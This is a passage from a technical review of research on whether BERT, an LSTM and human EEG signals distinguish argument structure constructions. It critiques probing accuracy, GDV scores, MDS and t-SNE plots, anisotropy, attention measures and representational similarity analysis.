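|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, input layer | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Linear SVM, input layer | 0.63 | 0.77 |
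| Linear SVM, best layer | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of logistic regression with GDV | 0.32 | −0.44 |
| Correlation of linear SVM with GDV | 0.26 | −0.52 |

The lowest GDV was −0.049, for the verb at layer 3. Logistic regression was less accurate around that layer (0.80 to 0.84) than at the input. None of the four correlations between accuracy and GDV across layers was statistically significant.

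Both of Kissane and colleagues' probes were linear, so an accuracy of 0.99 means that a flat boundary put 99% of the test examples on the correct side. This is direct evidence that the two kinds of verb are almost linearly separable in BERT. Kissane and colleagues infer that the verbs may not be linearly separable, reasoning that the GDV measures linear separability whereas probes can also detect non-linear distinctions. But to show a non-linear distinction, a linear probe would have to fail where a non-linear one succeeded, as would happen with the four corners of the square.

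Classes with a GDV of −0.049 can still be linearly separable. Two equal classes would have that score if they differed by about 0.55 standard deviations in each of 768 independent dimensions. They would overlap heavily in any one dimension, but a linear probe can add up the small differences to separate them by about 15 standard deviations (0.55 × √768). BERT's dimensions are correlated, so the real separation would be smaller, but a probe can still combine small differences across them.

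The correlations are also weaker evidence of disagreement than they appear. A more negative GDV means better separation, so the two measures agree when the correlation is negative, as it is for the sentence averages. With only 13 layers, counting the input, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. A rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and the value of −0.52 just misses this (p = 0.069).

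The accuracy of 0.99 may partly reflect what the probe learned about individual verbs. Kissane and colleagues put different combinations of verb and particle in the training and test sets, but "look", "get" and "take" occur in both sets with different particles. In training, "get" was always prepositional, "take" was always phrasal, and "look" was prepositional in 306 of 373 examples. All three kept their usual class in the test set, where they make up 365 of the 1,145 examples. A probe could therefore classify nearly a third of the test set correctly by learning the usual class of these three verbs.

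The test set also has only nine combinations. At the input layer, the verb's vector reflects the verb form and its position but not the particle. Misclassifying one verb, such as "depend" with its 150 examples, would give an accuracy of 0.87, which is what logistic regression achieved at that layer. The rise to 0.99 shows that later layers add information from the context, and the neighbouring particle is an obvious source. It is uncertain how well the probe would do on a wide range of new verbs.

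### When an algorithm finds a different grouping

Classes can be far apart relative to their spread without being the groups that a clustering algorithm returns. For example, sentence vectors might have two dimensions, one that reflects the construction, with centres six standard deviations apart, and one that reflects tense, with centres 20 standard deviations apart. If half the sentences with each construction are in the past tense, the GDV for the construction is about −0.40, much stronger than anything in Kissane and colleagues' results. But k-means, when set to find two groups, will divide the sentences by tense, even if the researcher standardises both dimensions first, because that split accounts for more of the variation.

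If k-means were set to find four groups, it would return the four combinations of construction and tense. A researcher who scored only the two-group result might wrongly conclude that the model had no clusters for constructions, even though they were the second most prominent division. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about plots. A plot that separates predefined classes as much as possible can misrepresent the data if something other than the classes produces the most prominent structure.

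When a clustering algorithm does recover the construction labels, the result is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy in two ways. Belinkov lists clustering among the methods that extract linguistic information without training new parameters, so it avoids the question of what the probe itself has learned. Recovering the labels also shows that the construction accounts for a large share of the variation in the hidden states, not just that a classifier can find it in some direction.

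*Light or Full Verb?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on light-verb constructions, such as "take a walk", in which the noun carries most of the meaning. The researchers averaged the hidden states of the object noun phrase, reduced the number of dimensions, ran a clustering algorithm and checked whether the clusters matched the light and full uses of verbs. In English, the two uses separated clearly in most models and layers, though the strength of the separation varied between model families. Some models were more consistent than others across English, French and Spanish.

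### What multidimensional scaling does to distances

To plot hidden states, researchers have to reduce 768 dimensions to two. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places each vector as a point on a plane so that the distances between points match the original distances as closely as possible. A common version minimises the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of distances.

A two-dimensional MDS plot generally can't preserve all the distances between points, although Ramezani and colleagues write that MDS does, and *Analysis of argument structure constructions in a deep recurrent language model* (2025), a companion study of an older type of network, repeats the statement. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, so the plot would misrepresent four constructions that were equally far apart in a model. If it arranged them in a square, for example, opposite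 constructions would appear 1.41 times as far apart as adjacent ones.

Some constructions will therefore look more alike than others even if they are not. Liu and Wu found the resultative and caused-motion constructions fairly close together in their MDS plots and attributed this to their shared idea of causing something. That may be right, but the average distances between the constructions in all 768 dimensions would be better evidence than the plots.

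MDS can also hide groups. In high-dimensional data, the distances between points are often all similar, and a two-dimensional plot can't reproduce that pattern. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 768-dimensional language-model vectors for 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. MDS produced a fuzzy cloud without useful structure. On the same vectors, t-SNE, which prioritises keeping neighbours together, showed many groups corresponding to topics such as mathematics and video games. Overlap in an MDS plot is therefore poor evidence that a model fails to separate constructions.

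### Why t-SNE can exaggerate clusters or hide them

The full name of t-SNE is t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding. For each vector i, it gives every other vector j a weight proportional to

exp( −d² / (2σ²) ),

where d is the distance from i to j. The weights around each vector add up to 1. The algorithm adjusts σ separately for each vector so that the weights cover roughly a chosen number of neighbours, called the perplexity. It then weights pairs of points on the plane by a similar rule, based on 1 / (1 + distance²), and moves the points until the two sets of weights match as closely as possible.

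This procedure discards information about how strong the clusters are. If every squared distance grows by the same amount C, each weight is multiplied by exp(−C / (2σ²)). This factor is the same for all the neighbours of a vector, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and the plot stays the same.

Suppose that vectors in the same cluster are at a squared distance of 1 and vectors in different clusters are at a squared distance of 4. The silhouette score measures separation as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. In this case a is 1 and b is 2, so the score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes a to 10.05 and b to 10.20, which lowers the score to about 0.015. The clusters are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same picture of both data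 sets.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that a plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data whose clusters hardly differ. They also took 200 points that were all equally far apart and showed that different changes to the squared distances, each of at most about 1%, led to very different plots.

The same property lets t-SNE filter out unrelated variation that is spread across many dimensions and so adds a similar amount to every squared distance. A t-SNE plot with clear islands and a GDV near zero may therefore both describe the same hidden states accurately. The plot shows which sentences are neighbours, and the GDV measures how much nearer they are than other sentences.

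t-SNE can also miss clusters that an algorithm could recover. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found real data sets whose neighbourhoods formed good clusters that the plot did not show. Better optimisation did not solve the problem, because a plot could score better on t-SNE's objective while showing the clusters less well.

Bergam and colleagues showed how fragile a t-SNE plot can be. They took 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the plot, although the distances between the original points had not changed. In so many dimensions, two ordinary points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the mean, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others.

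These problems affect how much we can infer from small islands within a construction. Ramezani and colleagues were unsure whether the islands they saw were real or artefacts of t-SNE. Liu and Wu, who used a perplexity of 30 rather than 100, interpret theirs as classes of verbs, with ditransitives dividing into a "give" type and a "tell" type. This division is plausible, and one could test it by labelling the ditransitives by verb type and comparing their distances in the original space.

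### When a few dimensions dominate

Raw distances can also mislead when the dimensions have very different scales. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the hidden states of randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, their average cosine similarity would be 0. The average was well above 0 in nearly every layer, and this unevenness is called anisotropy. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

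A high cosine similarity means little on its own. If two ditransitive sentences have a similarity of 0.95 and random pairs of sentences average 0.99, the ditransitives are less alike than an average random pair. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average for random pairs.

Much of the effect comes from a few dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a single dimension in layer 11 of BERT contributed 88% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. Removing it almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar, and similarities in the remaining 767 dimensions explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. The paper reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. The problem was concentrated in the later layers, so an apparent loss of information there may instead be a change in which dimensions dominate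 the distance.

These dimensions often respond to full stops or to the first position in the input, which can mislead studies that average token vectors. Suppose a full stop has a value of 20 in one dimension and all other tokens have 0. Ignoring BERT's special tokens, "Bob cut the bread." has five tokens and an average of 4 in that dimension, while "Bob cut the bread into the pan." has eight tokens and an average of 2.5. The transitive and caused-motion sentences would separate by length alone, in a dimension unrelated to either construction. Kissane and colleagues avoided this by removing punctuation.

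The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity do not necessarily have much effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, another language model, removing the dominant dimensions made very little difference.

They got the best results by standardising each dimension, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities between word vectors then agreed better with human judgments in all but the early layers of BERT, and the later layers did about as well as the middle ones. The first step of the GDV already standardises the dimensions, but MDS and t-SNE don't unless the researcher adds that step. A plot and a GDV for the same layer may therefore use different distances.

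Standardisation can hide groups when a dimension has a large variance because it separates the classes. In the example with 768 dimensions, the one that distinguishes the classes has a variance of 10 and the others have a variance of 1. With enough sentences, principal components analysis of the raw vectors would pick out that dimension first and show two clear groups. After standardisation, all 768 dimensions have the same variance, so the analysis no longer picks out the one that separates the classes. Reporting results both with and without standardisation, as Li and colleagues did for their sorting experiment, shows whether a grouping depends on this choice.

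## How separation by construction changes from layer to layer

Three studies have measured, layer by layer, how well a language model's hidden states separate argument structure constructions, one using a small network trained for the purpose and two using BERT. The layer with the strongest separation differs from study to study, and within BERT it also depends on which token the researchers look at.

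### A small network that reads word by word

Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) for *Analysis of argument structure constructions in a deep recurrent language model*. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time, and after each word it updates its state, a list of numbers that carries information from earlier words. Like Pythia and unlike BERT, it has no access to later words.

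The network had four layers: an embedding layer that turns each word into a vector, two LSTM layers, and an output layer that assigns a probability to every possible next word. The researchers trained it on 2,000 sentences written by GPT-4, 500 each for the transitive, ditransitive, caused-motion and resultative constructions. They represented each word by an arbitrary number rather than a vector from an existing model, so the network started with no information about word meanings.

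The constructions were already somewhat separate in the first layer. Separation grew in the second layer, was strongest in the third according to the GDV, and weakened slightly in the output layer. The transitive and ditransitive clusters stayed close to each other, which the researchers attribute to the network capturing their similarity.

Sentence length offers a simpler explanation. GPT-4 first produced varied sentences such as "She gave me her new dress". The researchers then changed the prompts so that each grammatical role always had the same number of words, which produced ditransitives such as "The manager offered employees bonuses". They also padded every sentence with blank tokens to match the length of the longest. Ramezani and colleagues generated sentences with GPT-4 in the same way for their BERT study. In their templates, transitives and ditransitives have five words, resultatives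 seven and caused-motion sentences eight. Padding these to eight words would add three blanks to every transitive and ditransitive, one to every resultative and none to the caused-motion sentences. An LSTM processes blanks like any other token unless it is set to skip them, so the two five-word constructions could end up close together for that reason alone.

The researchers used strict templates so that clusters would reflect differences in construction rather than vocabulary. But in these templates, length alone identifies every construction except the transitive and ditransitive. An untrained LSTM would have been a useful comparison, because its state also depends on how many words and blanks it has read.

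Training could also have increased the separation without the network learning anything about meaning. After "The cat chased the mouse", the next token is a blank in a transitive sentence and a preposition in a caused-motion sentence, so a network that keeps track of the templates predicts better. The researchers assigned arbitrary numbers to words in order to study structure without meaning. Their result shows that a network can learn from a small amount of text to separate sentence forms, but it can't show that the network pairs those forms with meanings.

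### Different tokens peak at different layers of BERT

Ramezani and colleagues applied the same measures to BERT, again with 500 GPT-4 sentences per construction. They examined the [CLS] vector and the vectors of four words that occur in every template: a determiner ("the" or "a"), the subject, the verb and the object. At each layer they calculated the GDV and trained a linear probe to choose among the four constructions. They describe the model in one place as fine-tuned on these sentences and in another as not fine-tuned. The second description is given for the hidden-state analysis, and the results apply to ordinary BERT only if that description is correct.

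| Vector | Probe accuracy at the input | Separation across layers (GDV) |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | chance (25%) | strongest at layer 2, weaker in layers 5–7, slightly stronger again in layers 8–12 |
| Determiner | chance (25%) | moderate and roughly constant |
| Subject | above chance | moderate and roughly constant |
| Verb | above chance | moderate at the input, then stronger from layer 1 to layer 12 |
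| Object | above chance | close to none at the input, much stronger from layer 5, strongest at layer 10 |

By layer 10, the object vectors were about as well separated as the [CLS] vectors at layer 2. The probes were over 90% accurate for every token from layer 2 onwards, or from layer 1 according to another passage in the same paper. For [CLS], probe accuracy dipped slightly in layers 5 to 7.

No single layer of BERT separates constructions best. Separation peaks early for [CLS] vectors, as it would if BERT handled constructions near the beginning of its processing, but late for verb vectors, as it would if BERT handled them at the end. *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) found surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. On that account, the [CLS] vectors separate constructions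 best where surface features are most prominent.

### How the words give the construction away

The results at the input show that the constructions have different vocabularies. BERT's input vector for "gave" depends only on the word, the segment and the position. In all four templates the subject is the second word, the verb the third and the object the fifth, so position doesn't distinguish the constructions unless the tokenizer has split an earlier word. The verb vectors can therefore differ by construction at the input only if some verbs are more common in some constructions than in others.

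Ramezani and colleagues instead suggest that accuracy is above chance because BERT's training has built information about how words are used into the input vectors. But the input vector for "gave" is the same in every construction, however much information it contains. If each verb occurred equally often in all four constructions, its vector would not help a probe tell them apart. The researchers do accept that some words, such as "give" in the ditransitive, are highly specific to one construction.

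If the first word, the determiner, is always "The", its input vector never varies and can't separate the constructions. That is consistent with the probe's accuracy of 25%, but not with the moderate separation that the researchers report from the input onwards.

From layer 1, each vector also contains information from the rest of the sentence, and the templates make that information very easy to use.

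| Construction | Template | Words | Determiners | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | The baker baked a cake | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ditransitive | The teacher gave students homework | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Caused-motion | The cat chased the mouse into the garden | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Resultative | The chef cut the cake into slices | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers of determiners and prepositions alone identify the construction. In layer 1, [CLS] receives a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and the proportions of determiners and prepositions in that mixture already differ between constructions. High accuracy after one or two layers is therefore expected from any model that mixes information between words.

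*'Layer su Layer'* (2026) studies the Italian noun-preposition-noun construction, as in its title, by training probes at each layer of four Italian models from the BERT family. It states the general requirement that the probe be weak and the task sufficiently complex. A linear probe is weak enough, but telling these four templates apart is not a complex task.

Ramezani and colleagues also don't describe testing their probes on sentences left out of training. Without such a test, part of the accuracy could come from fitting the training sentences. The 25% accuracy for [CLS] at the input doesn't show whether they tested on new sentences, because identical vectors would produce that figure either way.

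The steady rise in separation among the verb vectors is harder to explain by vocabulary. If the separation came only from which verbs each construction uses, it should have been strongest at the input, where the vector reflects little else. It grew instead, so the later layers must add information from the context. This could be the construction's meaning, but it could also be whether a determiner or a noun comes next and whether a preposition appears later.

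### Aligned tokens and scrambled sentences

The researchers considered the objection that their clusters might reflect sentence structure rather than constructions, and gave several replies.

The researchers aligned the tokens so that they compared verbs with verbs and objects with objects. This prevents spurious differences from comparing, say, a noun in one construction with a preposition in another. Neighbouring words can still influence the results, because a hidden state in BERT reflects the whole sentence. In "The cat chased the mouse into the garden", the vector for "mouse" can contain information about "into" even when it is compared only with other objects. The [CLS] vectors did not need alignment because they were already comparable.

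They had also kept sentences within each construction as uniform as possible. That strengthens the objection, because a property that never varies within a construction, such as having three determiners, is a perfect cue to it. Their third reply was that several kinds of token gave similar results. But the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence depend on the same surrounding words, so they would give similar results whichever property of the sentence was responsible.

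The most relevant reply is an experiment in which the researchers randomised the structure of the sentences within each construction. The clusters became significantly weaker. If the researchers did this by shuffling the words, each sentence kept its length and vocabulary, so these can't explain all of the original separation and word order must have contributed.

But shuffling removes the order of word classes along with the meaning, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Shuffling also produces strings unlike anything in BERT's training text, which might make the hidden states more erratic and blur any grouping. The researchers give no figures for the shuffled sentences. The most useful one would be the separation that remained after shuffling, because it would estimate how much length and vocabulary contribute by themselves.

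### Sentences from fiction and the *way* construction

Liu and Wu replaced the artificial sentences with 800 sentences from fiction. For each construction, they took 100 from the British National Corpus and 100 from the Corpus of Contemporary American English. Using a single genre reduces the risk that BERT separates the constructions by style. They kept the ditransitive, caused-motion and resultative constructions but replaced the transitive with the *way* construction.

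The *way* construction consists of a subject, a verb, a possessive that refers back to the subject, the word "way" and a phrase describing a path. The verb can describe the means of moving, as in "He fought his way to the top", or an action that merely accompanies the movement, as in "She whistled her way down the street", though some speakers find the second use odd. Neither verb normally implies movement, so constructionists attribute that meaning to the pattern. Luzondo Oyón, in *Revisiting Goldberg's Semantic Constraints on the 'Way' Construction*, uses corpus examples to challenge the claim that the path must be full of obstacles.

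In plots of the [CLS] vectors, the four constructions overlapped heavily in layers 1 and 2, began to separate in layer 3 and were most distinct in layers 4 and 5. Separation as measured by the GDV was strongest at layer 4, at about −0.072. The *way* construction formed the most compact and isolated cluster, which Liu and Wu take as evidence that BERT represents this construction as a highly schematic pairing of form and meaning.

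However, the "way" construction is the least schematic of the four, because only it has a fixed word. All 200 of its sentences contain "way", usually straight after "his", "her" or another possessive. BERT only has to pass information about that word to [CLS] for these sentences to form a tight group. A better test would add sentences such as "She blocked his way to the door", which has the same sequence of word classes as "He fought his way to the door" but describes no progress along a path. If those fell outside the cluster, the word "way" alone could not explain it.

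Natural sentences vary more in length than the templates, but Liu and Wu found them by searching for word-class patterns, so they share some of the templates' cues. The searches for resultatives required an adjective after a noun or pronoun, and those for caused-motion sentences required a preposition or directional adverb after the object. In the American half of the data, every ditransitive has a pronoun directly after the verb. Liu and Wu then checked the sentences by hand, which removed wrong examples but not these regularities.

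One of their probe results is also hard to reconcile with the data. They report that every probe performed at or near chance (25%) in layer 1 and that accuracy jumped above 90% in layer 2. But if "way" counts as the object in the *way* sentences, as their discussion of attention implies, a probe on the object vector could identify all of those sentences by that word, even from the input vectors. Guessing among the other three constructions would then be right a third of the time, which would bring overall accuracy to 50% (25% + 75% / 3). A figure near 25% is plausible only for [CLS] at the input, so the layer may be misnumbered or the object labelled differently.

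### How much separation a GDV of −0.072 represents

For four equally common constructions, the GDV can range from 0 to about −0.82, so −0.072 is about 9% of the way along the scale. It is more informative to convert it into a share of the variance. Let v be the proportion of the variation between sentence vectors that the construction accounts for. With four equally common and equally distinct constructions,

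average squared distance within a construction = (D/2) × (1 − v)

average squared distance between constructions = (D/2) × (1 + v/3),

where D is the number of dimensions. If the distances within each group are all about the same size, the average distance is close to the square root of the average squared distance, and

GDV ≈ ( √(1 − v) − √(1 + v/3) ) / √2.

Setting v to 0.15 gives (0.922 − 1.025) / 1.414, or about −0.073. So the construction, together with everything that varies with it, accounts for roughly 15% of the variation in Liu and Wu's [CLS] vectors at layer 4. The rest is among sentences with the same construction. Two sentences with the same construction are about 10% closer than two with different ones, which is a real effect for sentences from hundreds of unrelated passages of fiction. The 15% estimate will be less accurate if the distances vary widely.

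The score also averages over all pairs of constructions, which can hide large differences between pairs. If the ditransitive, caused-motion and resultative sentences overlapped completely and only the *way* sentences stood apart, three of the six pairs would have no separation. The GDV would still reach −0.072 if the difference between *way* and the rest accounted for about 16% of the variance. The probes show that BERT does distinguish the other three constructions, but the GDV can't show how much they contribute to the score. Reporting a GDV for each pair would show how much each pair is separated.

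### Why the best layer differs between studies

Both BERT studies used [CLS] vectors from the same version of the model, but these vectors separated constructions best at layer 2 for the GPT-4 sentences and at layer 4 for the fiction. One plausible reason is that a count of determiners and prepositions is enough to identify a template, whereas a longer sentence from a novel requires determining which words belong to the relevant clause. The studies also differ in their constructions and vocabulary, so this is a guess. Repeating the comparison with only the three constructions the studies share would test it.

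Liu and Wu also contrast BERT's early peak with the LSTM's late one. They suggest that self-attention lets BERT combine information from the whole sentence at once, while an LSTM has to build it up word by word. But the comparison doesn't support a conclusion about the two designs. The LSTM has only two layers between its embedding and its output, so any peak in the second counts as late. Liu and Wu also trained the LSTM only on the test sentences, whereas BERT had learned from a huge amount of other text. And BERT's own verb and object vectors peak late, so a transformer can produce either result.

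### Attention and the Fisher discriminant ratio

Both BERT studies also asked which words receive different amounts of attention in different constructions. Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, each of which calculates its own set of weights for mixing information between tokens. For every head, the researchers added up the attention that a given token receives from the others. They then compared these totals between constructions using the Fisher discriminant ratio,

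(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average totals for two constructions and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances. The ratio is high when the averages are far apart and the totals vary little within each construction.

The object had the highest ratios in both studies, followed by the verb, while the subject and [CLS] had low ratios. In the fiction data, the object's ratios peaked in layers 4 to 7. Liu and Wu conclude that BERT's attention specialises in the relation between the verb and the object. But the measure sums the attention the object receives from all tokens, so a high ratio doesn't show that the verb is involved.

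Sentence length can also raise the ratio. A transitive template has seven tokens and a caused-motion template has ten, including BERT's two special tokens. If every other token gives the object 10% of its attention, the total is 0.6 in the transitive sentence and 0.9 in the caused-motion sentence. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for each construction, the ratio is 0.09 / 0.02 = 4.5, even though the attention from each token is the same in both.

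Length would affect the subject in the same way, so it doesn't explain why the object scores higher. Position might explain it. All four templates are identical up to the verb and diverge on either side of the object. Many attention heads mainly link neighbouring words, so the object could receive different attention because its neighbours differ. Ramezani and colleagues caution that attention weights are hard to interpret and treat this analysis as a supplement. They also note that attention differs most for the object, whereas the hidden states differ most for the verb.

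### Looking for the same pattern in brain activity

The same research group then used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to test whether human brain activity also distinguishes the four constructions. The conference abstract *Neural Signatures of Argument Structure Constructions* (Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss, 2025) reports on 12 native English speakers who listened to 200 sentences written by GPT-4, 50 for each construction. The researchers compared the signal for the subject, verb and object across constructions. They found no features that differed for the subject, a few for the verb and the most for the object, mainly in the alpha band (brain rhythms around 10 cycles per second). A classifier choosing among all four constructions was right 30% of the time, against 25% by chance.

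*Convergent Representations of Linguistic Constructions in Human and Artificial Neural Systems* (Ramezani, Kinfe and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper, apparently analyses the same recordings in more detail. The researchers give the number of listeners as 10 in the abstract, 12 in the methods and 11 in the main results. They trained a classifier for each listener and each pair of constructions, using the signal at the object, and repeated this 1,000 times with shuffled labels.

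| Pair | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled labels | Words after the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive and resultative | 70.5% | 45.6% | only in the resultative |
| Caused-motion and ditransitive | 67.3% | 45.4% | only in the caused-motion |
| Transitive and resultative | 64.2% | 45.5% | only in the resultative |
| Caused-motion and transitive | 62.5% | 45.5% | only in the caused-motion |
| Ditransitive and transitive | 47.1% | 45.6% | in neither |
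| Caused-motion and resultative | 45.4% | 45.1% | in both |

The shuffled accuracy is below 50% because the researchers held out one sentence at a time for testing. This makes that sentence's construction slightly rarer than the other in the training data, so a classifier with no other information tends to guess the other one. For each of the first four pairs, accuracy was above 50% for all 11 listeners in the analysis, which would be very unlikely by chance, so something in the signal does differ between the two constructions.

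The last column suggests that the classifiers detect whether a sentence ends at the object. Transitives and ditransitives end there, as in "The baker baked a cake" and "The teacher gave students homework", if we count the second object of a ditransitive, as in the BERT study. Resultatives and caused-motion sentences continue with a phrase such as "into slices" or "into the garden". The classifiers succeed on every pair in which one sentence ends at the object and the other continues, and they fail on the other pairs. Computer-generated speech usually lengthens the last word of a sentence and lowers its pitch, and listeners may react to this or to the silence that follows.

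The four-way accuracy also fits this explanation. The four successful classifiers averaged 66%. A classifier that could tell with that accuracy whether a sentence had ended, then guessed between the two constructions in each group, would be right about 33% of the time. The observed four-way accuracy was 30%, so there is little sign of further information about the construction.

Ramezani and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the classifier depended on verbs it had learned. In a second analysis, they kept all the sentences with a given verb in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy fell slightly, and the pattern across pairs stayed the same. This control did not change where the sentences end.

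The researchers conclude that brains and language models represent constructions in similar ways, noting that in both, the differences emerge late, once there is enough information to identify the construction. But "late" refers to time in the sentence for a listener and to layers in BERT. A listener can't identify the construction at the subject because the sentences are still alike at that point, and the EEG signal there showed no differences. BERT has access to all the words at once, so the construction could be identified from the subject's vector with over 90% accuracy from layer 2.

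It is also doubtful that the researchers derived these predictions before they knew the results. The conference abstract had already reported the main findings. According to a drafting note left in the 2026 paper's preprint, a new paragraph about the predictions "makes the convergence argument feel planned rather than retrospective".

The other proposed similarity between the models and the brain is which constructions are hard to tell apart. BERT's probes most often confused the transitive with the resultative, which the researchers attribute to the fact that "The artist painted the wall blue" becomes a transitive without "blue". In the EEG data, classifiers separated that pair with 64% accuracy. The LSTM's results match the EEG data better, since its transitive and ditransitive clusters were close together, but those are also the two constructions with five words and no preposition. The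 researchers compared these patterns in words but did not calculate a correlation between the models and the EEG data. New recordings could at least remove the most obvious cue, which is that some sentences stop at the object, by ending every sentence with a phrase such as "on Monday". If a classifier could still separate the constructions at the object, that would be better evidence that the brain distinguishes them.

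## Comparing patterns of similarity: representational similarity analysis

Ramezani and colleagues described in words which constructions BERT and human listeners were most likely to confuse. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) quantifies such comparisons. It comes from neuroscience, where researchers had no obvious way to match the points in a brain scan to the units of a computer model. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing the distances between responses instead. They measured how much the brain's responses to each pair of pictures differed, did the same for the model, and correlated the two sets of differences.

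RSA works with anything that gives a distance for every pair of items, including hidden states, a linguist's classification and people's judgments. For example, Gries and Wulff counted how often people put each pair of sentences in the same pile. Their 16 sentences form 120 pairs, and one could correlate the 120 counts with the distances between a model's vectors for the same sentences. Unlike the clustering test, this wouldn't force the vectors into four groups.

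### From hidden states to one correlation

To test whether hidden states reflect constructions, RSA takes four steps:

1. Calculate the distance between the vectors of every pair of sentences. The results form a dissimilarity matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each sentence.
2. Build a matrix of the same size from the hypothesis, with 0 for two sentences that share a construction and 1 for two that don't.
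3. List the entries above the diagonal in each matrix, called the upper triangle, and correlate the two lists.
4. Shuffle the sentence labels many times to see how often a correlation that high arises by chance.

The entries below the diagonal repeat those above it. The diagonal holds each sentence's distance from itself, which is 0 in both matrices whatever the hypothesis. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* shows by simulation that including the diagonal can create convincing correlations between unrelated data sets.

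With a construction matrix of 0s and 1s, RSA relies on much the same contrast as the GDV, between the average distance within constructions (W) and the average distance between them (B). The Pearson correlation is

r = (B − W) × √(p(1 − p)) / s,

where p is the proportion of pairs that share a construction and s is the standard deviation of all the distances. RSA is therefore just as easily swamped by unrelated variation. In the earlier example with 768 dimensions, where a probe was 99.9% accurate and the GDV was −0.0008, r would be about 0.02. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, make the same point about sentence length: a probe may predict it accurately from vectors whose RSA correlation with length is small. What RSA adds is flexibility, because a hypothesis matrix can contain graded values and several hypotheses can compete to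 explain the same distances.

The choice of correlation also matters. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends Kendall's τ_A when some hypotheses predict many equal distances. τ_A is the proportion of pairs of distances that the two matrices rank in the same order, minus the proportion that they rank in opposite orders. Ties count towards neither, so a matrix of 0s and 1s can't reach a score of 1. For 16 sentences in four constructions, even perfect separation gives a τ_A of only 0.32. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, the more familiar Spearman correlation was higher for two simple category hypotheses than for the graded one that was true. A researcher who used Spearman could therefore wrongly conclude that a model's constructions were all-or-nothing categories.

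### An example with two verbs and two constructions

Suppose we have four sentences:

- Sentence 1: "Ann threw Bob the ball"
- Sentence 2: "Sam threw the pen onto the roof"
- Sentence 3: "Joe kicked Liz the can"
- Sentence 4: "Pat kicked the box into the hall"

Sentences 1 and 3 are ditransitive, and sentences 2 and 4 are caused-motion. The distances below are invented.

| Pair | What the sentences share | Distance | Construction matrix | Verb matrix |
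|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | verb | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | construction | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | neither | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | neither | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | construction | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | verb | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

The distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the construction matrix and 0 with the verb matrix. The verb still makes a difference, despite the correlation of 0. Sentences that share neither a verb nor a construction are 0.85 apart on average, while those that share a verb are 0.65 apart and those that share a construction are 0.45 apart.

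The verb's effect disappears because the verb matrix compares the same-verb pairs with all the other pairs, including the two that share a construction. Those two are so close that they bring the average distance for the other pairs down to 0.65, the same as for the same-verb pairs.

The two hypothesis matrices correlate negatively, at −0.5, because no two different sentences in this set share both verb and construction. When k verbs are crossed with k constructions, with one sentence for each combination, the correlation is −1/k. In the card-sorting design, which has four of each, it is −0.25. If a model's distances in that design correlated at 0.8 with the construction matrix and did not depend on the verb, their correlation with the verb matrix would be 0.8 × −0.25 = −0.2, so a correlation of 0 with the verb matrix would be a sign that the distances do depend on the verb.

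A partial correlation corrects for this overlap. If M stands for the model's distances, V for the verb matrix and C for the construction matrix, the partial correlation for the verb is

(r_MV − r_MC × r_VC) / √((1 − r_MC²)(1 − r_VC²)).

With the numbers above, the partial correlation for the verb is (0 + 0.83 × 0.5) / √(0.314 × 0.75), or about 0.85, and the one for the construction is 0.96. In a regression on both matrices, a difference in construction adds 0.40 to the distance and a difference in verb adds 0.20. Correlating each hypothesis with the distances separately would have missed the verb's effect, so rival hypotheses need to be fitted together.

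One can add further matrices, such as differences in sentence length or the number of shared words, but this can't separate two hypotheses that make identical predictions. In the templates that Li and colleagues used, each construction has its own combination of word classes. A matrix for "same combination of word classes" would therefore be identical to the construction matrix, and the partial correlation would be undefined because its formula would divide by zero.

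### Shuffling sentences instead of distances

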